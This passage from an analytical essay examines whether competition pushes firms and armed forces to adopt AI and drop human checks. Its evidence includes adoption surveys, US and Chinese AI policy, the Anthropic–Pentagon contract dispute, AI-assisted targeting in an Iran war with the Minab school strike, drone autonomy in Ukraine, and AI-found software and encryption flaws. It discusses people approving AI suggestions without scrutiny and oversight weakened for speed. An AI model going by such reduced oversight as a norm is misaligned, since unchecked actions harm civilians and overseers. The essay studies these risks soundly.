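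European official surveys, which leave out firms with fewer than ten staff, give higher numbers for some countries. In Germany, 37% of firms used AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland, 55% of firms used AI in spring 2026, up 17 percentage points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

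Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison calculates from the Census data that 40.7% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 21% to 24% in every size group below 50. The gap is wider in Germany, where 73% of large firms and 33% of small ones use AI, according to Retail-News' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026). *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) gives the German figures for 2025 as 57% and 23%, so the gap has grown from 34 to 40 percentage points, although adoption rose proportionally faster among small firms.

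Other measures are higher still. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of American businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but its data come from customers of the payments company Ramp, who are not a random sample of American firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. Whether "most companies" now use AI therefore depends on which firms a survey covers and what it counts as use.

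### Which sectors lag, and how deeply firms use AI

In May 2026, 39.7% of American firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). National data in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* show that agriculture, transport and construction also lag. Health care uses AI slightly more than average, but nursing and residential homes use it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

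This pattern fits differences in the kind of work better than differences in the strength of competition. Retailers face strong competition, with thin margins, customers who can easily go elsewhere, and frequent closures among weak shops, yet they adopt AI less than hospitals and clinics do. Language models can draft letters for an insurer but cannot do physical work such as stacking shelves.

Most adopters also use AI for only a few things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census data from the winter of 2025–26, found that 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions. More than two-thirds of the executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *KI in Unternehmen* (Engels and Scheufen, 2026) found that six in ten firms in German industry and related services now use AI, up from just under four in ten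 in 2024, but often only through free tools. The third premise is that rivals deploy AI in every use, and few companies are close to doing that.

### Companies that changed course

Some companies have automated customer service and then partly reversed the change. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. The company began recruiting people again but kept the assistant for routine questions. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 job cuts it had linked to a new voice bot, after the staff union said calls were increasing.

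As these two companies show, competition can also lead firms to bring back human workers, because bad service loses customers. Two cases are too few to show how common such reversals are. Competition corrects bad service best when customers notice the fault quickly, as they do when a chatbot misunderstands them.

In September 2025, a chart from the investment firm Apollo showed AI use among large American companies slipping from about 14% to 12%, which suggested a wider retreat. But use in the same group later rose, from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, as measured by the broader question.

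### China's AI Plus plan and the American AI Action Plan

Governments also push adoption. In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its AI Plus plan in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The State Council wants AI throughout six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation. It aims for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

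The plan calls for both speed and caution. Officials are to tolerate failed experiments and use public money and procurement to promote AI. They are also to assess risks to employment, steer innovation towards fields that create jobs, and introduce AI into government services in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion".

Progress is hard to judge because the plan does not specify what the 70% is a share of. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 37% of the population. That share must nearly double by 2027 if the target means people, but the target is much easier to meet if a new phone with a built-in assistant counts. Officials have since written plans for individual industries. In manufacturing, they intend to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises, according to the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing”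 Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These plans record what the government wants, and local officials with quotas have reason to count even trivial uses.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, has no such targets. It presents AI as a race for global dominance and describes slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, as a bottleneck. To create a "try-first" culture, it proposes sandboxes, in which companies can test AI under supervision with some rules relaxed, and national standards for AI in areas such as health care and farming. It also calls for federal agencies to give every employee whose work could benefit access to language models and training in their use.

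The plan singles out health care as slow to adopt AI, although in the Census figures its adoption rate is slightly above average, and large firms are well ahead of small ones. The plan and the figures could both be right if large hospitals use AI widely but only for minor tasks. The plan attributes slow adoption partly to organisations' distrust of AI and a lack of clear standards for managing its risks. If so, some safety rules would speed up adoption, contrary to the trade-off between safety and speed in the race models.

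### Forced, useful or fashionable

High adoption alone is not evidence of pressure from rivals. Two insurers may buy the same AI software in the same month because one fears the other, because it saves them both money, or because their directors attended the same conference. If fear of rivals is the cause, insurers should be more likely to adopt soon after a direct competitor does, and those that don't adopt should lose customers. But a new and better model could also have prompted both purchases. An event that affects only one insurer, such as a foreign parent company giving it an AI system, would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could then check whether that insurer's closest competitors adopt AI faster while insurers in other regions do not.

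Without such studies, the available evidence is mixed. In Germany, one company in three sees AI as a threat to its existence, according to *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) by Bitkom, an association of digital businesses. Most companies that use AI also told Bitkom they had become more competitive. But a company can be threatened by AI even if no rival adopts it. A translation agency, for example, may lose its customers to chatbots, and buying a chatbot would not win them back.

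Many firms without AI feel little pressure to adopt it. IAB's *Fast 90 Prozent der Betriebe ohne KI-Nutzung sehen keine Anwendungsmöglichkeiten* reports that two-thirds of German workplaces did not use AI in the second half of 2025, and that 88% of those saw no suitable use for it. Danish firms were eight times as likely as Romanian firms to use AI in 2025, although both can sell in the same European market. Many of these firms serve only local customers, but such a wide gap suggests that skills and the type of work affect adoption more than foreign competition does.

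American firms have also adopted AI at roughly the pace they planned. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% expected early in 2025 to be using it within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June. If firms had suddenly rushed to keep up with rivals, adoption would probably have exceeded those plans, although fear of rivals may have shaped the plans too.

Some companies may also be adopting AI because it is fashionable. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity in the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. If that gave a company a 1.4% cost advantage over a rival that spends $100 on each product, the company could undercut the rival by about $1.40, which would persuade few customers to switch. But a few firms may gain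 much more than the average, and their competitors would have more reason to worry.

The benefits may be real even where they are small. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that higher AI adoption went with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. The method removes fixed differences, such as one country always being richer than another, but it cannot fully rule out that firms adopt AI because they are already doing well. Yotzov and colleagues found that productive firms used AI more.

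Government offices don't face the same competition as companies, since a tax office cannot lose its taxpayers to another tax office. Yet the US Government Accountability Office found that 11 federal agencies nearly doubled the number of AI uses they listed, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Competition between those agencies is unlikely to explain the increase, but orders from senior officials, useful software and fashion could. A government may, however, give such orders because it fears falling behind another state.

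### Whether adopters drop human checks

A company can adopt AI quickly and still keep people in charge. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) describes a European Union survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized companies used AI or software that helps manage staff. 90% of the companies surveyed said that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automatic. Almost half did not trust AI with decisions about staff, and about half named legal uncertainty as a barrier to using it more.

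These answers show only who formally decides, and a person in that role can still approve dangerous actions, as the Claude Code testers did. Still, if competition were already forcing ordinary businesses to remove people from decisions, more than 2% of decisions should be automatic by now.

A government can remove human checks to save money even when it has no competitor to keep up with. From 2015, to help balance its budget, the Australian government used a simple automated calculation, without any AI, to find people it believed had received too much in welfare payments. Staff had previously investigated suspected overpayments themselves. Under the new scheme, known as Robodebt, the calculation spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, and the person had to prove the result wrong. The government later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

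## Adoption by armed forces

Most civilian employers use AI for a few tasks and leave the decisions to people. The third premise is more likely to apply to armed forces, because their opponents are trying to act faster than them and a defeat may be irreversible.

### The American order to become "AI-first"

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". He writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins".

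The newest commercial models must reach military users within 30 days of their public release, and officials must make this a primary criterion when they buy models. If a full trial took four months and a supplier released a new version every three, testers would always finish testing a version that the supplier had already replaced. Hegseth instead wants new tools tested in use, with operators giving feedback within days.

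The "blockers" that Hegseth wants to eliminate include obstacles in testing, certification, data sharing, contracting and hiring. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. That includes many military safety rules, which are departmental policy. One is a 2023 directive that autonomous weapons must let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Hegseth does not mention the directive, but he tells officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with his strategy.

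He also wants them to treat adoption rates as one of the "decisive variables". An AI system's funding will depend largely on figures for how much staff use it and what it does for their missions. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will face a budget review. A unit can raise its usage figures by drafting emails with a chatbot, and withdrawing a tool that has proved unreliable lowers them.

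Hegseth justifies the hurry by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may mean alignment in AI researchers' sense, though officials also use the word for agreement between offices. Either way, he is trading safety for speed, as in the race models. But he names no rival and writes that the United States is already ahead. In the Armstrong model, a large lead lets the leader be careful, whereas Hegseth writes as if only more speed can protect the American lead.

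Seven pace-setting projects are due to give their first demonstrations within six months. One develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes, and another gives the department's three million staff access to leading models. The order is evidence of what leaders want, though units may be slow to obey it. Still, it matches the third premise more closely than any of the civilian figures do.

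### How much the machine decides

The term "AI weapon" covers systems that leave very different decisions to the machine. Decision-support software finds and ranks possible targets, and a person decides whether to attack them. The main danger is that people approve its suggestions without checking them closely, as the Claude Code testers did.

A self-guiding weapon steers itself to a target that a person has seen and picked. The American Javelin anti-tank missile has worked this way since the 1990s. The person may be unable to call off the attack if a bus drives into the weapon's path.

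Operators give a target-selecting weapon only an area and a type of target, and nobody sees the specific target before the weapon attacks it. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. The Harpy doesn't need advanced AI because a working radar emits a signal that the drone can detect, but telling a soldier from a farmer is much harder.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

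Hegseth's strategy also requires the words "any lawful use" in every new contract for AI services within 180 days. A supplier that accepts the clause cannot forbid any use the law allows. No treaty specifically bans weapons that select targets, so a company that wants to keep its models out of them has to rely on its contracts.

Anthropic had such contracts. It loosened its terms for national security work but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

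The government responded within a day. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarises the actions this way in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and calls the government's record "slim".

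Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March and set aside one designation on 27 August. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, she found unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to block a second designation while the case went on. That designation was made under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the court weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of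 War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

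Thayer (2026), who supports the department, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that armed forces face uncertainty in their operations if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This concern is serious, because a commander would not want to discover in the middle of a battle that the supplier objected. It is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for their civilian work.

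The third premise depends on how a large customer can affect a supplier's limits. Anthropic kept its limits, and by March the administration was already replacing Claude with rival tools, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Other AI companies now know that refusing can lose them business. However, the dispute does not prove that the department planned to use Claude for either of the purposes Anthropic had banned.

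### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, two days after Anthropic's refusal. American forces planned their strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals. The system still included Claude. Even after the designation, the department's chief information officer allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests how hard it is for an armed force to give up a system once it relies on it.

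*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month. Choosing the targets took much longer. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" preparing their lists, and some of the American entries went back years.

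Reports differ on what the AI contributed. According to The Washington Post, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A March 2026 article in Air Force Times says that Claude ranked the targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. All these accounts describe decision support. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot and when.

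Maven may not have been superhuman at recognising objects. In Pentagon data published in 2024, it identified them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, but if the gap remained in 2026, commanders were accepting lower accuracy at that task in return for speed.

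Speed did not win the war. By July Cooper had told his superiors that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The campaign might have gone worse without AI, so this does not refute the first premise. But the war shows that an armed force can be far better than its enemy at finding and hitting targets and still not achieve its aims.

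### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media have reported 182 deaths, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but a wall had separated it from the base for about ten years, and the school had its own website.

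One explanation is outdated data. The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Office of Senator Tim Kaine published a letter to Hegseth complaining that staff had continued to revalidate the school as a legitimate target.

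*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blame human analysts, who they say overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school. They think AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have prevented it. According to Cohen's sources, the databases contained warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets.

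The evidence that AI contributed is less direct. O'Connor cites media reports that list over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and ignored warnings. Three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that the speed and scale of the operation may have prevented older targets from being rechecked. A former senior defence official cautioned the newspaper against assuming that Maven was involved, because the site had probably already been on a target list.

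These explanations mostly concern different steps of the same failure. Old data kept the school on the list, and commanders did not stop to act on the warnings. If AI contributed, it probably did so by increasing the number of targets people had to check in a short time. Armed forces made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1999 an American bomber destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners used outdated maps and their databases showed the embassy at its old address.

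When commanders skip a warning to save time, their behavior fits the third premise. But the United States and Israel were under pressure from a schedule they had set themselves, and Iran had no known targeting system of comparable speed. The strike is therefore good evidence that people drop checks when they want to move fast, but it does little to show that a rival's AI forced them to.

Most of what is known about the strike comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. According to Cohen, the military had not ordered the last stage of its usual review of the strike by early July. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. In September, UN-backed experts listed the strike on the school among possible American war crimes, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes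 in Iran strikes*.

Faster targeting also leaves less time to learn from the first mistake. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in 500 entries on a target list is a civilian building listed by mistake. A force that hits 50 targets a day would strike one about every ten days, and could investigate before the next. At 1,000 targets a day, it would strike about two on the first day. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. The department had just reduced its capacity to check. In February, Hegseth cut the staff of its civilian protection centre by about 90% and the regional command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one, according to Air Force Times.

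More AI could also make targeting safer. Since the strike, some experts have proposed software that would compare every target with public maps and flag the doubtful ones for a person to review. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for such features. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the first uses of the targeting tool Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, but the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, and that alone could have caused more deaths.

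### Jamming and onboard guidance in Ukraine

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides have another reason to delegate, which is that pilots can lose contact with their drones. The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by radio while watching its video. A jammer near the target broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, so the video freezes and the commands stop arriving. Even without a jammer, hills and buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. The connection is therefore most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot needs it most.

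Onboard guidance lets a drone keep steering towards its target after its radio is jammed. The pilot marks the target on a screen while the connection still works, and a small computer on the drone then finds the same object in each new camera image and steers towards it. Other software compares the ground below with stored images, so that a drone can navigate when satellite positioning is jammed too.

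A guidance system can be worth using even if it is less accurate than a pilot. Suppose a pilot hits 80% of targets when the connection holds, but it holds in only a quarter of flights. The pilot's overall hit rate is then 20%. A guidance system that hits 60% of targets with or without a connection triples that rate. The pilot would do better only if the connection held in more than three-quarters of flights. The first premise depends on AI outperforming people, but here an armed force can gain from a less accurate system because the enemy has cut its pilots' connection.

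Published hit rates support this, though not very firmly. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the number of drones needed per hit falls from almost seven to 1.3. Such figures depend on the weather, the target and the jamming, and makers of guidance systems have an interest in high ones.

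Reported results are much weaker for weapons that find their own targets. In March 2026 Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He said it works better in large offensives against targets in the open. Bondar's figure concerns reaching a target, whereas Matviyuk's concerns recognising one.

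The use of AI in drones has grown from a low base. Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, according to Bondar, out of well over a million drones that year. In 2025 the company Auterion agreed to supply it with 33,000 guidance kits under a $50 million Pentagon contract, about $1,500 each. Ukrainian military intelligence reported the same year that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. This claim comes from Russia's enemy, and finding a suitable computer in a drone's wreckage does not show how well its software works.

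Both sides can also beat jamming without AI by using drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands for ten kilometres or more. The cable adds weight and can snag on trees, but it keeps the pilot in control until impact. Jamming therefore puts strong pressure on both sides to find a solution, but it does not force them to choose autonomy.

Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Air Force Times leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. Matviyuk says this is to protect civilians, but he also wants to use people "less and less" as operators. These companies work for a country fighting a larger enemy for its survival, which is about as much competitive pressure as the second premise could require. They still keep a person at this step, which counts against the idea that such pressure soon removes every check, although a machine that misses half its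 targets also gives them a practical reason to do so.

### What is known about China

China's People's Liberation Army has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have to judge its use of AI from its doctrine and purchases. In a 2019 white paper, the government wrote that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. In 2022 President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Chinese military writers, much like US defense secretary Pete Hegseth, expect AI to help commanders understand a battle and decide faster than the enemy.

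CSET examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. In a 2025 study of 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024, it found that most suppliers that had won at least two contracts were not traditional state-owned arms makers. This makes fast adoption more plausible, because in Horowitz's theory a military innovation spreads more easily when civilian industry already produces most of it.

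In October 2025, Reuters reviewed tenders, patents and research papers and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The state arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model and could drive itself on support missions at 50 kilometres per hour. Researchers in Xi'an wrote that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. The researchers were describing their own system, and their comparison covers only speed.

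A tender is evidence that an office wanted to buy something, but it does not show whether the product works, how many units have it or whether commanders use it. The PLA can also keep its most sensitive purchases secret. The Chinese records are therefore better evidence of what the PLA wants than of how fast adoption is moving. None of them shows that the PLA has stopped requiring human approval for attacks.

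Chinese experts describe serious difficulties with military AI. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for a 2024 study and found worries about scarce military data, vulnerable networks and sensors, inadequate testing, and systems too unreliable to trust. Some of these experts may exaggerate problems to win research money, but American officers complain about many of the same ones.

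### Why armed forces adopt AI slowly

Data is the hardest of these problems to fix. Minab was not an isolated case. According to The Decoder, American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. At least two American intelligence databases have never been connected to the main target database. A new model can arrive within 30 days, but it will rank old entries as quickly as current ones, and someone still has to check what now stands at each address. Hegseth's strategy addresses access to data more than its accuracy. It requires an office that refuses to share data to justify the refusal within seven days.

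Testing is hard because wars are rare and enemies adapt. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. General Daniel Simpson said it had been trained on the wrong data. A commander could have worked around the frequent errors if the system had reported low confidence when it was likely to be wrong. In May 2025, before issuing his AI strategy, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He said the cut would remove duplication and save money, so competition is at most part of the explanation.

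Trained people are also scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, calls targeting a moribund career field that declined over two decades while the armed forces concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could hardly find people for the work. A shortage of reviewers limits how much a careful force can gain from AI. Targets pile up if software proposes them faster than analysts can vet them, as radar contacts did for the navy's officers. Commanders then have to leave the unvetted targets alone, train more analysts, or strike without a proper review, which is the only way to hit them all immediately.

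Commanders' distrust is harder to measure, but Hegseth's orders suggest that officers were not adopting AI as fast as he wanted. The orders include a board to remove barriers, monthly rankings of projects by speed, and budget reviews for exercises without AI. Some of the officers' reluctance is probably habit, but some is reasonable, because the officer who approves a strike remains responsible for it. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director for American forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that a commander, "not a machine or a software engineer", would ultimately be held responsible for a strike.

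## Whether this is an arms race

Whether the United States and China are in an arms race over military AI depends on how much each is reacting to the other. Hegseth's memo calls military AI a race, but an armed force can also adopt AI quickly for its own reasons, such as needing fewer staff.

### What separates an arms race from other contests

An arms race has to be military and mutual. OpenAI and Anthropic respond to each other's releases, but they compete for customers and staff, so their rivalry is commercial. Two states that enlarge their armies to fight separate wars are not in an arms race either, because neither is responding to the other.

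One test of an arms race is whether a side would cut back if its rival stopped. In the decade after the Cold War, the United States cut its stock of nuclear warheads by about half, which suggests that many of them existed because of the Soviet ones. If every Chinese AI company closed, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would still compete with one another, and they would probably still spend most of the $650 billion they announced for 2026. By this test, commercial rivalry drives most American spending on AI.

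States can also compete to adopt a general-purpose technology. Both can gain, since Chinese hospitals get no worse when American ones adopt AI. The outcome can still affect wars. In the comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued that the United States had won a race to develop the car, which was why its army had trucks in the Second World War while Germany's still relied on horses. Others replied that Germany was short of oil and had less industry, so an early lead in car technology would hardly have helped. These are only readers' opinions, but the replies fit Ding's view that broad industrial strength matters more than being first.

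### Jervis's security dilemma

States that want only to protect themselves can still end up in an arms race. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany began building a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis considers this only half right, because the British fleet could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

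The severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose the northern navy spends an extra $100 million on forces that could attack the south. If defence is cheap, the south might need only $50 million to feel as safe as before. The north might answer with $25 million, and so on, until the two have spent about $200 million in total. If each side instead needs $1.50 to offset every dollar the other spends, the responses grow to $150 million, $225 million and $338 million, and the race stops only when one side runs out of money or gives up.

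Attacking can also be better than defending in a crisis, if whoever strikes first gains a large advantage. Even a government that wants peace may then attack because it expects the other side to.

The dilemma also depends on whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress cannot invade anyone, but a tank can defend a border or cross it. Jervis combines the two questions to get four situations:

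| | Attack has the edge | Defence has the edge |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and arms races are likely. | The dilemma exists but is milder. Peaceful states can often find policies that leave both fairly safe. |
| **Others can tell attack from defence** | There may be no dilemma, but aggression is possible. A state that buys offensive weapons gives others a warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. |

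Jervis thinks most of history fits the top right. He places Europe before the First World War close to the top left, because its leaders believed attack had a big advantage. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong. He argues that if the leaders had understood the weapons they already owned, Europe would have been in the bottom right, and nobody would have had a reason to strike first.

### Software flaws and Claude Mythos Preview

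Computer security is a hard case for this scheme, because attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws in software. A model that finds a flaw is equally useful to a company that wants to repair it and a spy who wants to exploit it.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, about two months after announcing the programme, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a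 weaker model.

Such a head start helps defenders more when both sides find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and the defender's and the attacker's models each find 300. If each model finds a random selection, about 90 flaws will be found by both, so the attacker still has 210 to use after the defender has repaired everything it found. If both models find the same 300, the attacker has none left. Defenders therefore benefit from having tools similar to the attackers', provided the defenders get theirs first.

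Repairs also take time to reach users. If a hospital installs an update 60 days after its release, attackers have 60 days to study the update, work out which flaw it removes and break in. Defence probably has the advantage on a phone that updates itself overnight, while attack probably has it on a factory controller that nobody has updated in ten years. Outsiders cannot see whether a government's hackers report the flaws they find or keep them secret. Computer security therefore belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, and its column depends on how fast people install repairs.

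The pressure on rivals is uneven too. When an American company repairs a widely used program, its Chinese users become safer without needing an AI model. But nobody in Project Glasswing will check the software that China's armed forces wrote for themselves. The armed forces need a comparable model of their own to do that, so the first two premises hold fairly well in this case.

### The weaknesses in encryption

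Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing one product does not remove them. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

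The companies reported an advance in mathematics, not a working attack on everyone's messages. They withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three American agencies had already said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Many operators have probably put it off because it is expensive, disruptive and requires replacing equipment, as Segal (2026) points out in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

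Switching to new encryption late leaves old secrets exposed. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). If a ministry needs three years to switch, it sends its last message under the old encryption in year 3. If its messages must stay secret for ten years, that one must stay secret until year 13, but a rival that learns to break the old encryption in five years can read it from year 5.

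If a rival wants only to protect itself, the discoveries force it to replace equipment but not to adopt AI, because it can install the new encryption without knowing how anyone found the weaknesses in the old. Spy agencies face more pressure to adopt AI, because they want to read other people's messages while the old encryption is still in use.

The discoveries could also alarm a rival that has no such plans. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the American government had been talking in secret since the summer. Officials in Beijing now know that the NSA heard about the weaknesses months before the public did. The companies may have meant only to help defenders, but China cannot verify how the NSA used those months.

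The Trump administration had a similar worry about China. VandeHei reports that it asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China could steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The request was partly meant to deny a rival an advantage, though asking companies to stop does not look like racing. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's objection that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

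Chinese models have at least related abilities. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes an open competition in which China published 119 proposals for new data security standards and invited researchers worldwide to attack them. Researchers reported 556 findings in two months. Chinese AI models helped find 63 of the weaknesses, 25 of them critical. This work is defensive because it removes bad designs before anyone relies on them. The systems tested were experimental, so the results do not show that Chinese models can find weaknesses in encryption that has survived decades of attacks.

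### The case that the United States and China are racing

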